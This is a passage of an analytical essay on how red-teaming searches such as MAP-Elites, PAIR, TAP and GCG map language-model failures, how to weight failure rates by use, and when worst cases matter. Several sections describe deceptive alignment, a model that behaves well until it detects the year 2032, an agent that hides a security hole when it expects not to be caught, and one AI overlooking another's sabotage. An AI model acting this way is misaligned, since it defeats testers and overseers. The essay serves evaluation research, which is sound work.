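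Each cell covers an enormous number of possible prompts, but MAP-Elites stores only the highest-scoring one that the search tried there. Apart from random variation in the responses, that prompt's score is a lower bound on the worst case for the cell, and it provides almost no information about the average. A cell where one prompt in a million succeeds can have the same score of 1.00 as a cell where every prompt does.

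A MAP-Elites map is therefore a grid of local maxima. The number of failing cells measures how widely failures are spread across the chosen styles, not how common they are. Manley and Wasserman's principle concerns the proportion of cases in which an object would respond. The map gives the proportion of cells that contain at least one such case, which could be very different.

*Fig* (2026) describes a system that builds scenarios for several AI agents. In its deception tests, five models went through each of 31 scenarios three times. At least one attempt to deceive occurred in 25 scenarios (81%), while the attempt rate was 55%. At least one attempt in 15 trials is an easy standard to meet. Even if the chance of deception were only 5% on each trial, 54% of scenarios would meet it.

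Random variation between responses makes the problem worse. Munshi and colleagues used a setting that lets a model answer the same prompt differently each time, but their algorithm scores each new prompt only once. Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Extract-QD Framework*, explain that MAP-Elites then tends to keep "lucky" candidates, whose one test went unusually well. A lucky prompt is also hard to remove, because only a prompt that scores even higher, through merit or luck, can replace it.

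This would distort a map of Model B, which misbehaves with probability 0.02 in every context. If the search spread 15,000 queries evenly over 625 cells, each cell would get 24 queries and have a 38% chance of recording at least one failure. The map would show about 240 failing cells scattered over the grid, even though no prompt would elicit the behaviour more than 2% of the time. Retesting the stored prompts would reveal the mistake, since only about five of the 240 would fail again. Flageat and colleagues build such retests into their version of the algorithm, which uses a quarter of its evaluations on candidates already in the archive (their term for the grid and its contents).

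Munshi and colleagues found failures in 94% of the cells their search filled for Llama-3-8B, but even that does not prove that most prompts make the model fail. The search made about 38 queries for every cell it filled, so a model that failed at random on 7% of queries, whatever the prompt, would on average show failures in the same share of cells. For GPT-OSS-20B, a random failure rate of about 1.6% would match the map. These rates show that many different models could have produced the same map. They do not estimate the models' real failure rates, because the search did not spread its queries evenly and kept altering the prompts that had done well.

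### Five searches of the same grid

Munshi and colleagues ran four other searches with the same budget of 15,000 queries and placed the resulting prompts on the same grid. One drew prompts at random, and the other three used the published attack methods PAIR, TAP and GCG. The next table gives the number of cells each search filled and how many of those were failing cells.

| Search | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
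|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 370 of 394 (93.9%) | 146 of 227 (64.3%) |
| PAIR | 291 of 384 (75.8%) | 73 of 395 (18.5%) |
| TAP | 255 of 261 (97.7%) | 68 of 160 (42.5%) |
| Random prompts | 30 of 33 (90.9%) | 3 of 5 (60.0%) |
| GCG | inconsistent figures | 0 of 217 (0%) |

Nearly two thirds of the cells that MAP-Elites filled for GPT-OSS-20B were failing, compared with fewer than a fifth of those that PAIR filled. PAIR filled many more cells but found a strong prompt in fewer of them, and GCG filled 217 cells without finding a failure in any. Munshi and colleagues count the higher density as an advantage of MAP-Elites, which it is for collecting failures. But the density ranged from 0% to 64% depending on the search method, so it is not a property of the model alone.

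In all four searches with usable figures for both models, a larger share of the filled cells fails for Llama-3-8B than for GPT-OSS-20B, by 30 to 57 percentage points. A map therefore seems more trustworthy for ranking two models under the same search than for measuring the size of either model's region.

Guided searches usually find more than random ones. In *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied models that take both images and text, and their guided search found three to five times as many kinds of failure as random search did on the same budget. In *Manifold of Failure*, MAP-Elites mostly added breadth, and random search did almost as well on the worst case. Random prompts reached 1.00 on Llama-3-8B and 0.97 on GPT-OSS-20B, even though they filled only five cells of the second grid.

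### Empty cells

A blank cell on the map is unexplored and may not be safe. Mouret and Clune give two reasons why a cell may stay empty: no candidate has that combination of features, or the search failed to produce one. The second reason applies to GPT-OSS-20B. MAP-Elites filled 227 cells and left 398 empty, while PAIR filled 395 on the same model, so PAIR must have filled at least 168 cells that MAP-Elites left empty.

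Even if MAP-Elites found the true worst case in every cell it filled, GPT-OSS-20B's failing cells could make up anywhere from 23% of the grid (if all the blank cells are safe) to 87% (if none are). For Llama-3-8B, the range is 59% to 96%. These ranges overlap, so the first map alone cannot establish that Llama-3-8B has the larger failing region.

Higher coverage narrows the range but does much less to limit the worst case. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) applied MAP-Elites to models that grade the steps of another model's reasoning. They distinguish cells a search has visited, cells where it has found a failure, and cells with an established upper limit on how bad a failure can be. A published coverage figure normally refers to visited cells, but readers may mistake it for such a limit.

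To show the difference, Shihab and Afrin built an artificial grid of 576 cells and assigned each a known severity, up to a maximum of 1. MAP-Elites explored the grid while an idealised repair fixed every cell it reached. The worst remaining cell had a severity of 0.95 when the search had covered 55% of the grid, still 0.95 at 82%, and 0.62 at 96%. They also prove that coverage below 100% cannot by itself guarantee a lower worst case, because the search may have missed the worst cell.

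Guaranteeing a limit on severity in untested cases requires an assumption about how quickly severity can change from one case to the next. If severity changes by at most L per unit of distance, every possible case lies within distance r of a tested one, and no tested case scored above ε, then no case can score above ε + Lr. The assumption is reasonable where severity varies smoothly, but Angell and colleagues' results with paraphrases suggest that for language models L may be too large for the limit to be useful.

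### A ceiling of exactly 0.50

On GPT-5-Mini, MAP-Elites, PAIR and TAP all peaked at exactly 0.5, the threshold, which Munshi and colleagues interpret as a safety boundary that no search could breach. The scoring method is an equally plausible explanation. The paper's settings give a weight of 0.5 each to the judges' yes-or-no verdicts and probabilities. If the score is the sum of the two weighted parts, a response that neither judge calls unsafe can't score above 0.5, however high the probabilities. GCG's top score on GPT-OSS-20B was also 0.5, although other searches reached 1.00 on that model.

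On this reading the result is still good for GPT-5-Mini, since the judges would never have voted against it. But the distance of its mean, 0.47, from 0.50 would then reflect how the judges express confidence, and the mean would not show that the model's answers were moderately harmful.

Mitra's map has a similar ceiling, but the cause is simpler. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's highest score was 0.4 in every type of prompt, which is the score that the judge, a phrase-matching program, gives to any response it finds ambiguous. Mitra calls this "robust refusal" in the conference abstract, but in the full paper describes the same responses as uniformly ambiguous and admits that a larger search might have got further. Because the program could not classify the answers, the scores are weak evidence that the model refuses.

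Some of the figures in *Manifold of Failure* also contradict one another. On Llama-3-8B, GCG reportedly covers 7.2% of the cells, or 45, but has 173 failing cells. The text describes GPT-5-Mini's total score as the lowest of the three models, but the table lists it as 213.2 and GPT-OSS-20B's as 165.8. Coverage for random prompts on GPT-5-Mini appears as both 9.01% and 4.96%. The cell counts in a table comparing the models add up to 489 rather than 625, perhaps because the table leaves out cells that no search filled.

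When Munshi and colleagues replaced their measure of harm with a simpler measure of toxicity, the mean score fell to 78% of its original value in all three models. This is also odd, because three separate experiments would be very unlikely to give the same percentage. The researchers argue that such scores should fall in proportion, so these figures may have been calculated rather than measured. The main results are consistent with each other, however. The numbers of filled cells match the coverage percentages, and dividing the total scores by those numbers gives the stated means.

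### A map that records rates

*FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) maps the failures of two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer SDXL Turbo, with a method that avoids several of these problems. Its prompts combine 758 things, such as a dog or a clock, with 437 attributes, such as a colour or an action. The search starts with each thing alone, then adds one attribute, then a second, which makes about 7.36 million possible combinations. The generator makes 25 images for each prompt tried, and another model checks whether they match the description. A prompt counts as failing if its success rate is below 80%. Each point on this map is an estimated rate, close to the elicitation probability p(x), whereas a cell in a MAP-Elites map holds the best of many tries.

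When a prompt fails, the search skips all more specific versions of it. If the generator can't draw a dog, for example, asking for a jumping dog would reveal little.

| Prompt | Failing in Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Failing in SDXL Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Thing alone | 162 of 758 (21.3%) | 91 of 758 (12.0%) |
| One attribute | 113,418 of 134,816 (84.1%) | 108,111 of 150,170 (72.0%) |
| Two attributes | 133,850 of 303,893 (44.0%) | 331,740 of 889,487 (37.3%) |
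| Total | 247,430 of 439,467 (56.3%) | 439,942 of 1,040,415 (42.3%) |

At every level of detail, a smaller share of SDXL Turbo's prompts fail. It still has far more failures in total because it passes more of the early tests, and after each pass the search tries many prompts that are more specific. Chen and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, and the same caution applies to any map whose search goes further into some models than others.

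The skipping rule assumes that failures persist as prompts become more specific. To check this, Chen and colleagues sampled 1,000 of SDXL Turbo's failing prompts and tried the more specific versions that the search would have skipped. Over 98% of those also failed. Failures in this map therefore come in whole branches, like Model C's family of related contexts, and a short description such as "a rubber band" can stand for thousands of failing prompts. Some of the failures are probably errors by the checking model, which agreed with people on 96% of things but only about 85% of attributes.

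It is doubtful whether misbehaviour in language models has the same nested structure. An image generator that can't draw a clock is unlikely to manage a blue one, because each added detail is another demand on its ability. There is no such reason to expect misbehaviour to persist as a prompt gets more detailed. One more sentence in the context might make a compliant model refuse, or a well-behaved one comply. FailureAtlas could still find cases where the added sentence causes misbehaviour, because it keeps exploring below every prompt that passes. But where the added sentence prevents misbehaviour, the search would mark a whole branch as failing when parts of it were safe. Nobody seems to have repeated the 98% test on a disposition such as deception, though it would be useful to do so.

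### What the chosen features leave out

Maps of similar models can have opposite shapes. *Manifold of Failure* describes Llama-3-8B's failures as one massive basin. *ProbeLLM* (2026) plots the failures of 12 models by similarity of meaning and finds many small, separate clusters for a close relative, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models with a few compact clusters are stronger ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they tested different versions of Llama and looked for different failures. The axes also matter, because a model that fails on many unrelated subjects could easily form a single block on a grid that sorts prompts only by style. A description such as "one basin" or "many islands" is therefore incomplete unless it names the features on the axes.

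The maps in *ProbeLLM* also contain only failures, so a compact cluster could mean either that the models fail on nearly every prompt about a subject or that the search tried that subject many times.

Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, tested what a map's features can detect by deliberately breaking AI customer-service agents. One experiment removed a tool that the agent needed for certain tasks, such as cancelling a flight reservation. The agents then failed every tool-dependent task they had previously passed (three for an airline agent and six for a shop agent). These failures were obvious in the affected cells of the map, but the overall number of passes rose slightly, from 25 to 27 out of 50 for the airline and from 20 to 21 out of 48 for the shop, because chance variation in the other tasks outweighed the damage.

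This is because a defect can lower a suite's overall pass rate by at most b/N, where N is the number of tests and b is the number that currently pass and that the defect can affect. For the airline, this limit was 3/50, or six percentage points. The breakdown was real, but the first measurement exaggerated its effect because the intact agent was also unreliable on these tasks. When Yadav ran seven airline tasks three more times each, the intact agent passed only 3 of 21 attempts and the broken agent passed none.

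In another experiment, Yadav changed the instructions so that the agent always handed the customer over to a human. Transfers in the airline's hand-written tests rose from 36% to 84% of conversations. For the shop, none of the tests had a label that mentioned transfers, so no cell could show the fault. The shop's overall pass rate on the hand-written tests fell by 17 points, so this time the average revealed the fault better than the cells did. Yadav recommends adding descriptors of what an agent does, such as whether it transfers the customer, to those that describe the test.

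Both descriptors in *Manifold of Failure* describe the prompt's style, so the map could miss a disposition that depends on subject matter. Dubiński and colleagues found such a disposition in a GPT-4o model trained partly on insecure code. They tried several coding-related contexts besides the system prompt they had used in training, and all of them raised the rate of misaligned answers. Two kinds of code template had the strongest effect, and a note about a Python programmer had a weaker one. These contexts share a subject, but they could fall almost anywhere on a grid of indirectness and authority, and a search whose prompts never mentioned code would miss them.

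## Do size and shape depend on how contexts are counted?

An eliciting region can change size even when the model, the prompts and the features on the map stay the same. Suppose a scorer rates how indirect each prompt is, from 0 to 1, and a model misbehaves whenever the rating, a, is at least 0.8. The region covers 20% of the axis. If another scorer reported a² instead, the prompts would stay in the same order, but the boundary would move to 0.64 and the region would cover 36% of the axis. If the scorer reported the square root of a, the region would cover about 11%. If size is instead measured as a share of real prompts, and only one in a thousand has a rating of 0.8 or more, the region makes up 0.1% of actual use.

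The choice of scale can also reverse a comparison between models. The next table adds a second model, which misbehaves whenever a is at most 0.25.

| Scale | Region of the first model (a ≥ 0.8) | Region of the second model (a ≤ 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 20% | 25% |
| a² | 36% | 6% |
| Square root of a | 11% | 50% |

Unlike length and weight, indirectness has no natural unit, so there is no single right scale for it. In *Manifold of Failure*, GPT-5-Mini rated every prompt for indirectness and claimed authority, the two axes of the maps, so the number of failing cells depends partly on how that model distributes its ratings. It may use some ratings far more than others. Munshi and colleagues list the 12 most severe of the cells in which all five of their additional models failed. Of those cells' 24 coordinates, 22 take only five of the 25 possible values. The maps also have horizontal bands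 at certain levels of claimed authority. Munshi and colleagues attribute these bands to thresholds at which the target models recognise authority, but a scorer that clusters its ratings could also produce them.

Some comparisons hold on every scale. If one model's region lies inside another's, it can't be larger under any weighting. But counts of failing cells don't show that one region contains the other. The worst case over a fixed set of prompts also doesn't depend on the scale, which is an advantage over size.

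### Weighting by use

Software engineers usually avoid the problem by weighting each input by how often it occurs in real use (the operational profile). The region's size is then its share of real prompts, which doesn't depend on the scale. If the scorer switches from a to a², the boundary and the users' prompts move together, so the region still contains one prompt in a thousand.

Weighting faults by use can reverse the conclusion drawn from simply counting them. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, describes a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

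The drawback is that size then depends on the users as well as the model. Two groups of users can run the same program and see very different failure rates. Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, adds that the rate is especially sensitive to the mix of inputs when ordinary inputs lie close to a large failing region. Suppose real prompts are spread evenly from 0.50 to 0.79 on the original scale, so that the first model never misbehaves. If users become slightly more indirect and their prompts range from 0.53 to 0.82, the model will misbehave in 7% of uses. The same shift would matter much less if the failing prompts were thinly scattered.

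The best weighting therefore depends on its purpose. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues distinguish testing to find and remove defects from testing to assess a program's reliability. Chen, Kuo and Liu (2009) report in *Application of a Failure Driven Test Profile in Random Testing* that testers assessing reliability often draw inputs from the operational profile. Testers looking for bugs often give every input the same chance of being selected, so that any bug might turn up.

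Neither weighting is obviously right for a disposition. A disposition may concern circumstances that never arise, and an operational profile gives those no weight. Equal weights avoid this problem, but the evaluator must again decide what to treat as equal. The choice between weightings resembles Vetter's contrast between fragility in falls and fragility in all situations, and an evaluator has to make that choice before calling a region large or small.

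### The cell method

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) developed a way to calculate failure rates from an operational profile. Their method divides an image classifier's possible inputs into small cells. For each cell, it estimates the share of real inputs that fall there and the probability that the classifier gets such an input wrong. It then multiplies these two numbers for each cell and adds up the results to get the overall failure probability.

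Here is an invented example with four cells:

| Kind of context | Usage weight | Failure rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Less common | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| Unusual | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.00009 |
| Very rare | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.00050 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.00077 |

The rarest cell accounts for only one use in a thousand but about 65% of the failures. A plain average of the four failure rates would be 0.128, or 166 times the true rate.

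A tester who drew 1,000 real contexts at random would have a 37% chance of drawing none from the rarest cell. Testing each cell separately solves that problem, but the total then depends heavily on a weight that is hard to measure. Suppose the developer has a log of 10,000 uses, ten of which fall in the rarest cell. Allowing for chance, the true weight could plausibly be between 0.0005 and 0.0018, so the total could be between about 0.0005 and 0.0012.

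The number of cells also grows rapidly as inputs get more complex. Zhao, Huang and colleagues suggest testing only the most heavily used cells, until they cover perhaps 99% of use, and assuming a failure rate for the rest. In the example, the first two cells cover 99%. If the tester assumes that the other two always fail, the estimated overall failure rate is 0.0102, which is 13 times the true rate. If the tester assumes that they fail as often as the tested cells do on average, the estimate is about 0.00018, less than a quarter of the true rate. The shortcut works badly when failures are concentrated in rare contexts, which is the case that matters most in safety testing.

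Weighting by use sometimes made a large difference in the experiments. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it lowered the average error rate across cells from 0.107 to 0.037. For CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, it lowered the rate only slightly, from 0.238 to 0.234. In a simpler problem with points on a square, it raised the estimate from 0.0030 to 0.0049, because many inputs lay near the border between classes, where the classifier made most of its mistakes.

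The published confidence limits may be too narrow, however. For the points on a square, the upper limit is 0.004899, barely above the estimate of 0.004891. The formula uses the square root of the variance, but the listed variance gives the published limit only if the square root is left out. If the listed figure is a variance, the limit should be about 0.0088.

Each cell in a map like the one in *Manifold of Failure* records a worst case rather than a typical rate, so the map can't provide the failure rates for this calculation.

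### What would have to change for language models?

The cell method assumes that every input in a small enough cell has the same correct answer. This should hold for images, since those with different correct labels tend to be at least a certain distance apart, but not for text, where a small change to a sentence can reverse its meaning. The method also assumes that inputs within a cell are equally likely and that estimates for different cells are independent.

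Where a cell contains no labelled data, a vote among the classifier's own predictions decides which answer is treated as correct. If the classifier is consistently wrong in such a cell, its errors will count as correct. Zhao, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these cells would need another method, such as human labelling.

Zhao, who helped develop the cell method, has since described how it would have to change. Because many tasks take several turns, the unit might be a whole conversation, which needs a definite start and end. The profile would have to cover users, languages and conversation histories as well as topics. The uncertainty of the result would have to include mistakes by the people or models who judge the responses. Earlier turns affect later ones, so 2,000 responses may contain much less information than 2,000 independent tests.

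The wording and format of prompts can also affect failure rates. Zhao cites a finding by Sclar and colleagues that changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning could shift LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A cell such as "billing questions" therefore has no single failure rate until someone specifies how often users choose each wording and format.

Researchers have carried out parts of this programme. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested four models on two sets of coding tasks and two of reading comprehension, then varied how much each set counted. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on the other. Its combined score would be 87% if nine tenths of the questions came from the easier test, and 59% if nine tenths came from the harder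 one. The same change would lower Claude Sonnet 4.5's score only from 89% to 85%.

These weights came from benchmark sizes or the researchers' choices, not from records of use. The tests measured ability rather than misconduct, and every task began in a fresh session. GPT-4o's swing may also be exaggerated, because its 55.2% is the lowest of the four models' scores on the harder test, yet it ranks above two of the others in the paper's description of the corresponding plots.

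*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) extends the approach to several AI agents working together. It estimates the weights from a usage log and reports each as an interval that narrows as the log grows. This would suit the rare cell in the invented example, whose weight was the main source of uncertainty. Zhao describes full validation of the combined approach as an open research task. Nobody appears to have applied the cell method to a language model's misconduct with weights taken from real use.

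### Points, strips and blocks

Software testers also classify faults by the shape of the region of inputs where they cause failures. In a block pattern, the failing inputs fill one or a few compact areas. This can happen when a program looks up a wrong value in a table and uses it for a range of temperatures and pressures.

A strip pattern is long and narrow, and often results from a boundary in the wrong place. Chen, Leung and Mak (2004), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, give the example of a program that should check whether x + y is greater than 4 but instead checks whether it is greater than 3. It fails only when the sum is above 3 and no more than 4. If x and y each range from 0 to 10, these inputs form a diagonal strip that covers 3.5% of the square.

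In a point pattern, the failing inputs are scattered singly or in tiny clusters, as when a program fails only on multiples of 97. A single internal error can also cause failures in several separate parts of the input space. Bishop explains that this happens when the calculations before the error turn very different inputs into the same internal value.

Blocks and strips seem to be much more common than points in numerical programs, according to the evidence reviewed in *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009). Bishop examined 30 faults in two programs written to shut down a nuclear reactor, and every fault caused failures over connected regions. Numerical programs consist largely of smooth calculations, so nearby inputs usually go through the same steps and trigger the same error.

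Bishop admits that the programs were fairly simple and that many of the faults were large ones that developers had caught early. Researchers at Ulm University were more sceptical, calling the clustering of failures a common assumption that nobody had yet shown to be true.

If failures cluster, testers can find them faster by spreading out their tests. When one input passes, its neighbours will probably pass too, so the next test should be far away. Chen, Leung and Mak's method, adaptive random testing, generates ten random candidates and measures how far each is from the nearest input already tested. It then tests the candidate with the greatest distance. In 12 numerical programs with deliberately inserted errors, the method needed 1% to 52% fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure.

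The saving can't be much larger than that. Suppose a single block covers 1% of the possible inputs, and the tester knows its size and shape but not its location. Random testing takes 100 tests on average to hit it. A grid of 100 evenly spaced tests is certain to hit it, on average after about 50 tests. Chen, Kuo and colleagues report a proof that no strategy can reduce the average by more than half without information about where the failures are. The measured saving of 52% is above this limit, but within the experiment's margin of error. If the failing inputs are scattered points, spacing out the tests helps little, because a pass on one input is almost no evidence about nearby inputs.

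Language models are a hard case for this method. Chen, Kuo and Liu note that its advantage shrinks when inputs have more dimensions and when failing regions are more numerous or less compact. The method also needs a measure of distance under which nearby inputs tend to fail together. For programs whose inputs aren't numbers, Chen, Kuo and colleagues suggest counting the relevant categories in which two inputs differ. But this requires knowing which categories are relevant, and Angell and colleagues' paraphrase results suggest that people can't reliably guess this for a language model.

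### What could shape tell an evaluator?

The shape of a region can matter in a conversation, because each message changes the context only slightly. Bishop simulated a similar situation by changing a program's inputs in small random steps. Failures came in runs. Just after a run, the inputs were still close to the failing region and likely to enter it again. The risk fell the longer the program went without failing.

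The time between runs depended mainly on the region's surface area, not its volume, because a gradual path has to cross the surface to get in. Two regions of equal volume could therefore pose different risks in long conversations. No one seems to have measured this in language models, and their conversations may not move in random steps.

A two-dimensional map can also make a rare fault look large. One fault that Bishop studied caused only one failure in 10,000 random tests, yet it filled the whole of some two-dimensional plots. The fault depended on only one or two inputs. When a plot varied other inputs and held these fixed at values that caused a failure, every point on it failed.

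Quality-diversity maps can similarly exaggerate the size of a failing region. Suppose one in 10,000 prompts mentions a certain subject, and a model misbehaves on those prompts, whatever their style, and on no others. A search that sorts prompts by style could find one such prompt for every cell, and the whole map would count as failing. An evaluator could check for this by drawing ordinary prompts at random from each cell and measuring how often the model misbehaves.

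Shape is weaker evidence of how easy a fault is to repair. Munshi and colleagues describe GPT-OSS-20B's scattered failures as "patchable" holes, but they didn't try to patch any. Scattered failures might instead be harder to repair than a single block. Bishop's analysis shows that neither inference is safe, because one internal error can produce many separate regions, and a single correction would then remove them all. Researchers could find out by repairing one region and mapping the model again. If distant regions also disappear, they probably had the same cause.

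### Do failing regions survive a defence?

Munshi and colleagues make a bolder claim about shape. They argue that no continuous defence can remove a failing region without spoiling safe prompts. These defences rewrite or filter a prompt before the model reads it, and a defence is continuous if similar prompts remain similar afterwards.

The argument comes from *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026), which gives a computer-checked proof. Let f(x) be the harm score of prompt x, τ the threshold for a failure, and D(x) the prompt after the defence has acted. The defence must leave every safe prompt unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must also leave unchanged any prompt z at the edge of the safe set Z, where the score is exactly τ.

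Now take an unsafe prompt x near z. Let K be the most by which the defence can multiply the distance between two prompts, and L the most by which the harm score can change per unit of distance. After the defence, x is at most K times its original distance from z, so its score can't be far below τ. In the version that Munshi and colleagues use:

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L · K · dist(x, Z)

Munshi and colleagues tested three defences on Llama-3-8B and report zero violations of this bound. But with their own figures, a violation was practically impossible. They give τ as 0.5, L as 6.75 and K as between 13.14 and 22.95, so the right-hand side is negative at any distance greater than about 0.003 to 0.006, depending on the defence. A harm score can't be negative, so the bound excludes no possible score at those distances.

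Their framework allows two measures of distance. One is distance on the map, where each cell is 0.04 wide, so the bound gives no information beyond about a seventh of a cell at best. The other is distance between sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. For embeddings of length 1, a distance of 0.006 means a cosine similarity of about 0.99998, so the bound would be informative only for prompts that are almost identical in meaning.

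Bhatt and colleagues demonstrate this more clearly by applying simulated defences of increasing reach to a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo with 82 filled cells. The number of cells that stayed unsafe fell from 55 under the weakest defence to none under the two strongest, but the bound held for every cell under every defence. Since the bound holds even when a defence removes every failure, it is not evidence that failures persist.

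A further theorem guarantees that some failures persist, but only if G > ℓ(K + 1). Here G is how steeply the harm score rises at the edge of the region, and ℓ is the most the score changes per unit of distance along the path on which the defence moves prompts. For Llama-3-8B, Bhatt and colleagues estimate G at about 5 and ℓ at about 1, and they assume a hypothetical defence with a K of 1, so the condition holds (5 > 2). With the values of K that Munshi and colleagues measured, the right-hand side would be between 14 and 24, and the condition would fail.

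Munshi and colleagues also define G differently, as the smallest amount by which any score in the region exceeds the threshold. They put this at 0.375. But if the score varies continuously, it must fall to the threshold at the edge of the region, so the smallest excess is zero.

Real defences may not meet the theorem's conditions. A paraphraser rewrites safe prompts as well as harmful ones, and a filter usually rejects prompts abruptly at a cut-off. Bhatt and colleagues exclude abrupt filters from their result, along with safety training and checks on the model's output. Even where the theorem applies, the prompt that must get through may score exactly τ, and a developer can set τ so that the response to that prompt is harmless.

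The measurements on Llama-3-8B are more informative than the bound. The perplexity filter in the next table screens out text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the constitutional rewriter revises text according to a written set of principles. The cell counts follow from the published percentages.

| Defence | Filled cells | Failing cells | Failing share of filled cells | Original failing cells that still failed | Highest score |
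|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 394 | 370 | 93.9% | | 1.00 |
| Perplexity filter | 329 | 310 | 94.2% | 76.5% | 1.00 |
| Paraphraser | 318 | 283 | 89.0% | 70.0% | 1.00 |
| Constitutional rewriter | 117 | 107 | 91.5% | 27.3% | 1.00 |

The constitutional rewriter barely changed the highest score or the failing share of filled cells. Yet the number of failing cells fell by 71%, and only 27.3% of the cells that originally failed still did. Munshi and colleagues emphasise the small change in the failing share, but the share changed little because the number of filled cells fell almost as steeply as the number of failing ones.

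The fall doesn't prove that the rewriter made the other cells safe either. Only ten filled cells were safe after the defence, so at least 259 of the original 370 failing cells must have been blank. The search may have missed them, or the rewriter may have moved their prompts to other parts of the map. To find out how many of these failures the defence prevented, researchers could send each of the 370 original prompts through the rewriter several times and record how often the model still gave a harmful answer.

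## When does a single worst case matter more than the size of the region?

The answer depends on who or what selects the contexts. Ordinary users bring whatever tasks they have, so a failing region does harm in proportion to its share of actual use. An attacker looks for contexts that work, so the worst one the attacker can find with the available time, money and skill matters more than the region's size. A model with aims of its own might behave badly only where it expects to succeed, and well wherever it expects to be caught. Its eliciting region could then be tiny and still reveal more about its dispositions than the rest of the map.

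### A model that waits for an opportunity

Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The region of contexts that trigger the change has no weight in today's operational profile, so every figure weighted by use is zero, but in 2032 that region would cover all use. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study worst cases because this kind of shift in the mix of inputs can make a rare failure much more likely.

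A tester who thought of the date could type it into a prompt, but there are too many possible conditions to guess them all. Some would be hard to fake, such as a year of news that the model can check against many sources. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes deceptive alignment as a particularly dangerous case. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which means finding contexts where the model behaves badly and training it on them. This may fail if nobody can find those contexts, so the Center is looking for ways to estimate the risk without running the model on particular inputs.

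Suppose an AI agent writes sound code in one context but would insert a hidden security hole in a related one. If the agent could recognise the second context as its chance to do so, it already has, in some sense, the information that the tester lacks. The tester can easily check a proposed context by running the model and reading the output, but finding one is hard, and researchers hope that access to the model's internal workings will help. A reliable method for finding such contexts might also be used, for example, to find the signal that makes one AI system overlook another's sabotage.

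Asking the model how it would behave is not a reliable shortcut, because it could lie, or might not know even if it is honest. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that severe behaviour may appear only in a few edge cases, which a model would find hard to imagine when predicting what it would do.

A search for the context that produces the worst output has to exclude attack prompts. Otherwise it will usually find one first, and a prompt that works on almost every model reveals little about what the model being tested would do if left alone. Nobody has a fully satisfactory rule for excluding them. One option is to count only contexts that could arise without anyone trying to make the model misbehave. That would include one in which the year is 2032 and exclude a string of optimised gibberish.

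Manley and Wasserman's principle, which concerns the proportion of cases, can accommodate a region this small. We can describe the family "contexts in which misconduct would go unnoticed" without mentioning the failures, and a model might misbehave in all of that family even though it makes up only a millionth of all contexts. Model A also has one bad context in a million, but if that context is gibberish, there is no such family around it. To tell the two models apart, a tester would have to vary whether the misconduct would be noticed and hold everything else fixed, because one bad context can't establish that a model misbehaves throughout the family.

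### If one failure would be a catastrophe

Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* for worst-case standards because failures can be so severe. In most AI research a success rate of 99.9% is excellent, but in safety research the other 0.1% could include a catastrophe. A safety claim has to rule out failures, so on this view the few cases that failed are more informative than the success rate. Averages are an especially poor guide when harm is fat-tailed. A few rare events then account for much of the total harm, and an ordinary sample will probably contain none of them. If the harm is also irreversible, nobody can use the first failure to prevent a second.

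A small region is even less reassuring given how heavily people use these systems. Angell and colleagues note that users can query a model billions of times a day. If a model fails on average once in a billion uses, a billion uses a day give a 63% chance of a failure on the first day and a 99.9% chance within a week.

Size still matters when failures are severe. Expected harm is the sum of w(x) · p(x) · L(x) over all contexts, where L(x) is the loss from a failure in context x. Model C fails about 1,000 times as often as Model A in random use, so A does more expected harm only if its failures are more than about 1,000 times as bad. They easily could be, if A helps someone make a pathogen and C is only rude. But if the two models' failures are equally bad, C is more dangerous, however severe those failures are.

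*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method called RARETRAP. It estimates how likely a model's response is to exceed each level of severity when prompts are drawn from a stated distribution, and it describes the regions where the severe responses occur.

Navaie would presume any non-zero rate of catastrophic failure unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise. But Navaie also concedes that the inputs to a general-purpose system are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can settle its failure rate. Taken literally, these two positions would prevent anyone from ever approving such a system. Navaie's principle of evidence-proportionality is more workable. It requires stronger evidence for a safety claim when the failures it rules out would be more severe and harder to reverse. Aviation's target of at most one catastrophic failure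 in a billion flight-hours is only an analogy here, because AI has no comparable record from which to calculate such a rate.

Researchers don't yet widely follow worst-case standards. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found worst-case or adversarial results in four. All four came from red-teaming and robustness, the two areas where such testing is the subject of the research. This is a rough indication, since the sample was small and only one person classified the papers.

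### What people can do and what real use may unlock

Attackers and hidden opportunities require different tests, which Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls human-bounding and generalization-bounding elicitation. The paper is about dangerous capabilities, but the distinction also applies to choosing a worst case.

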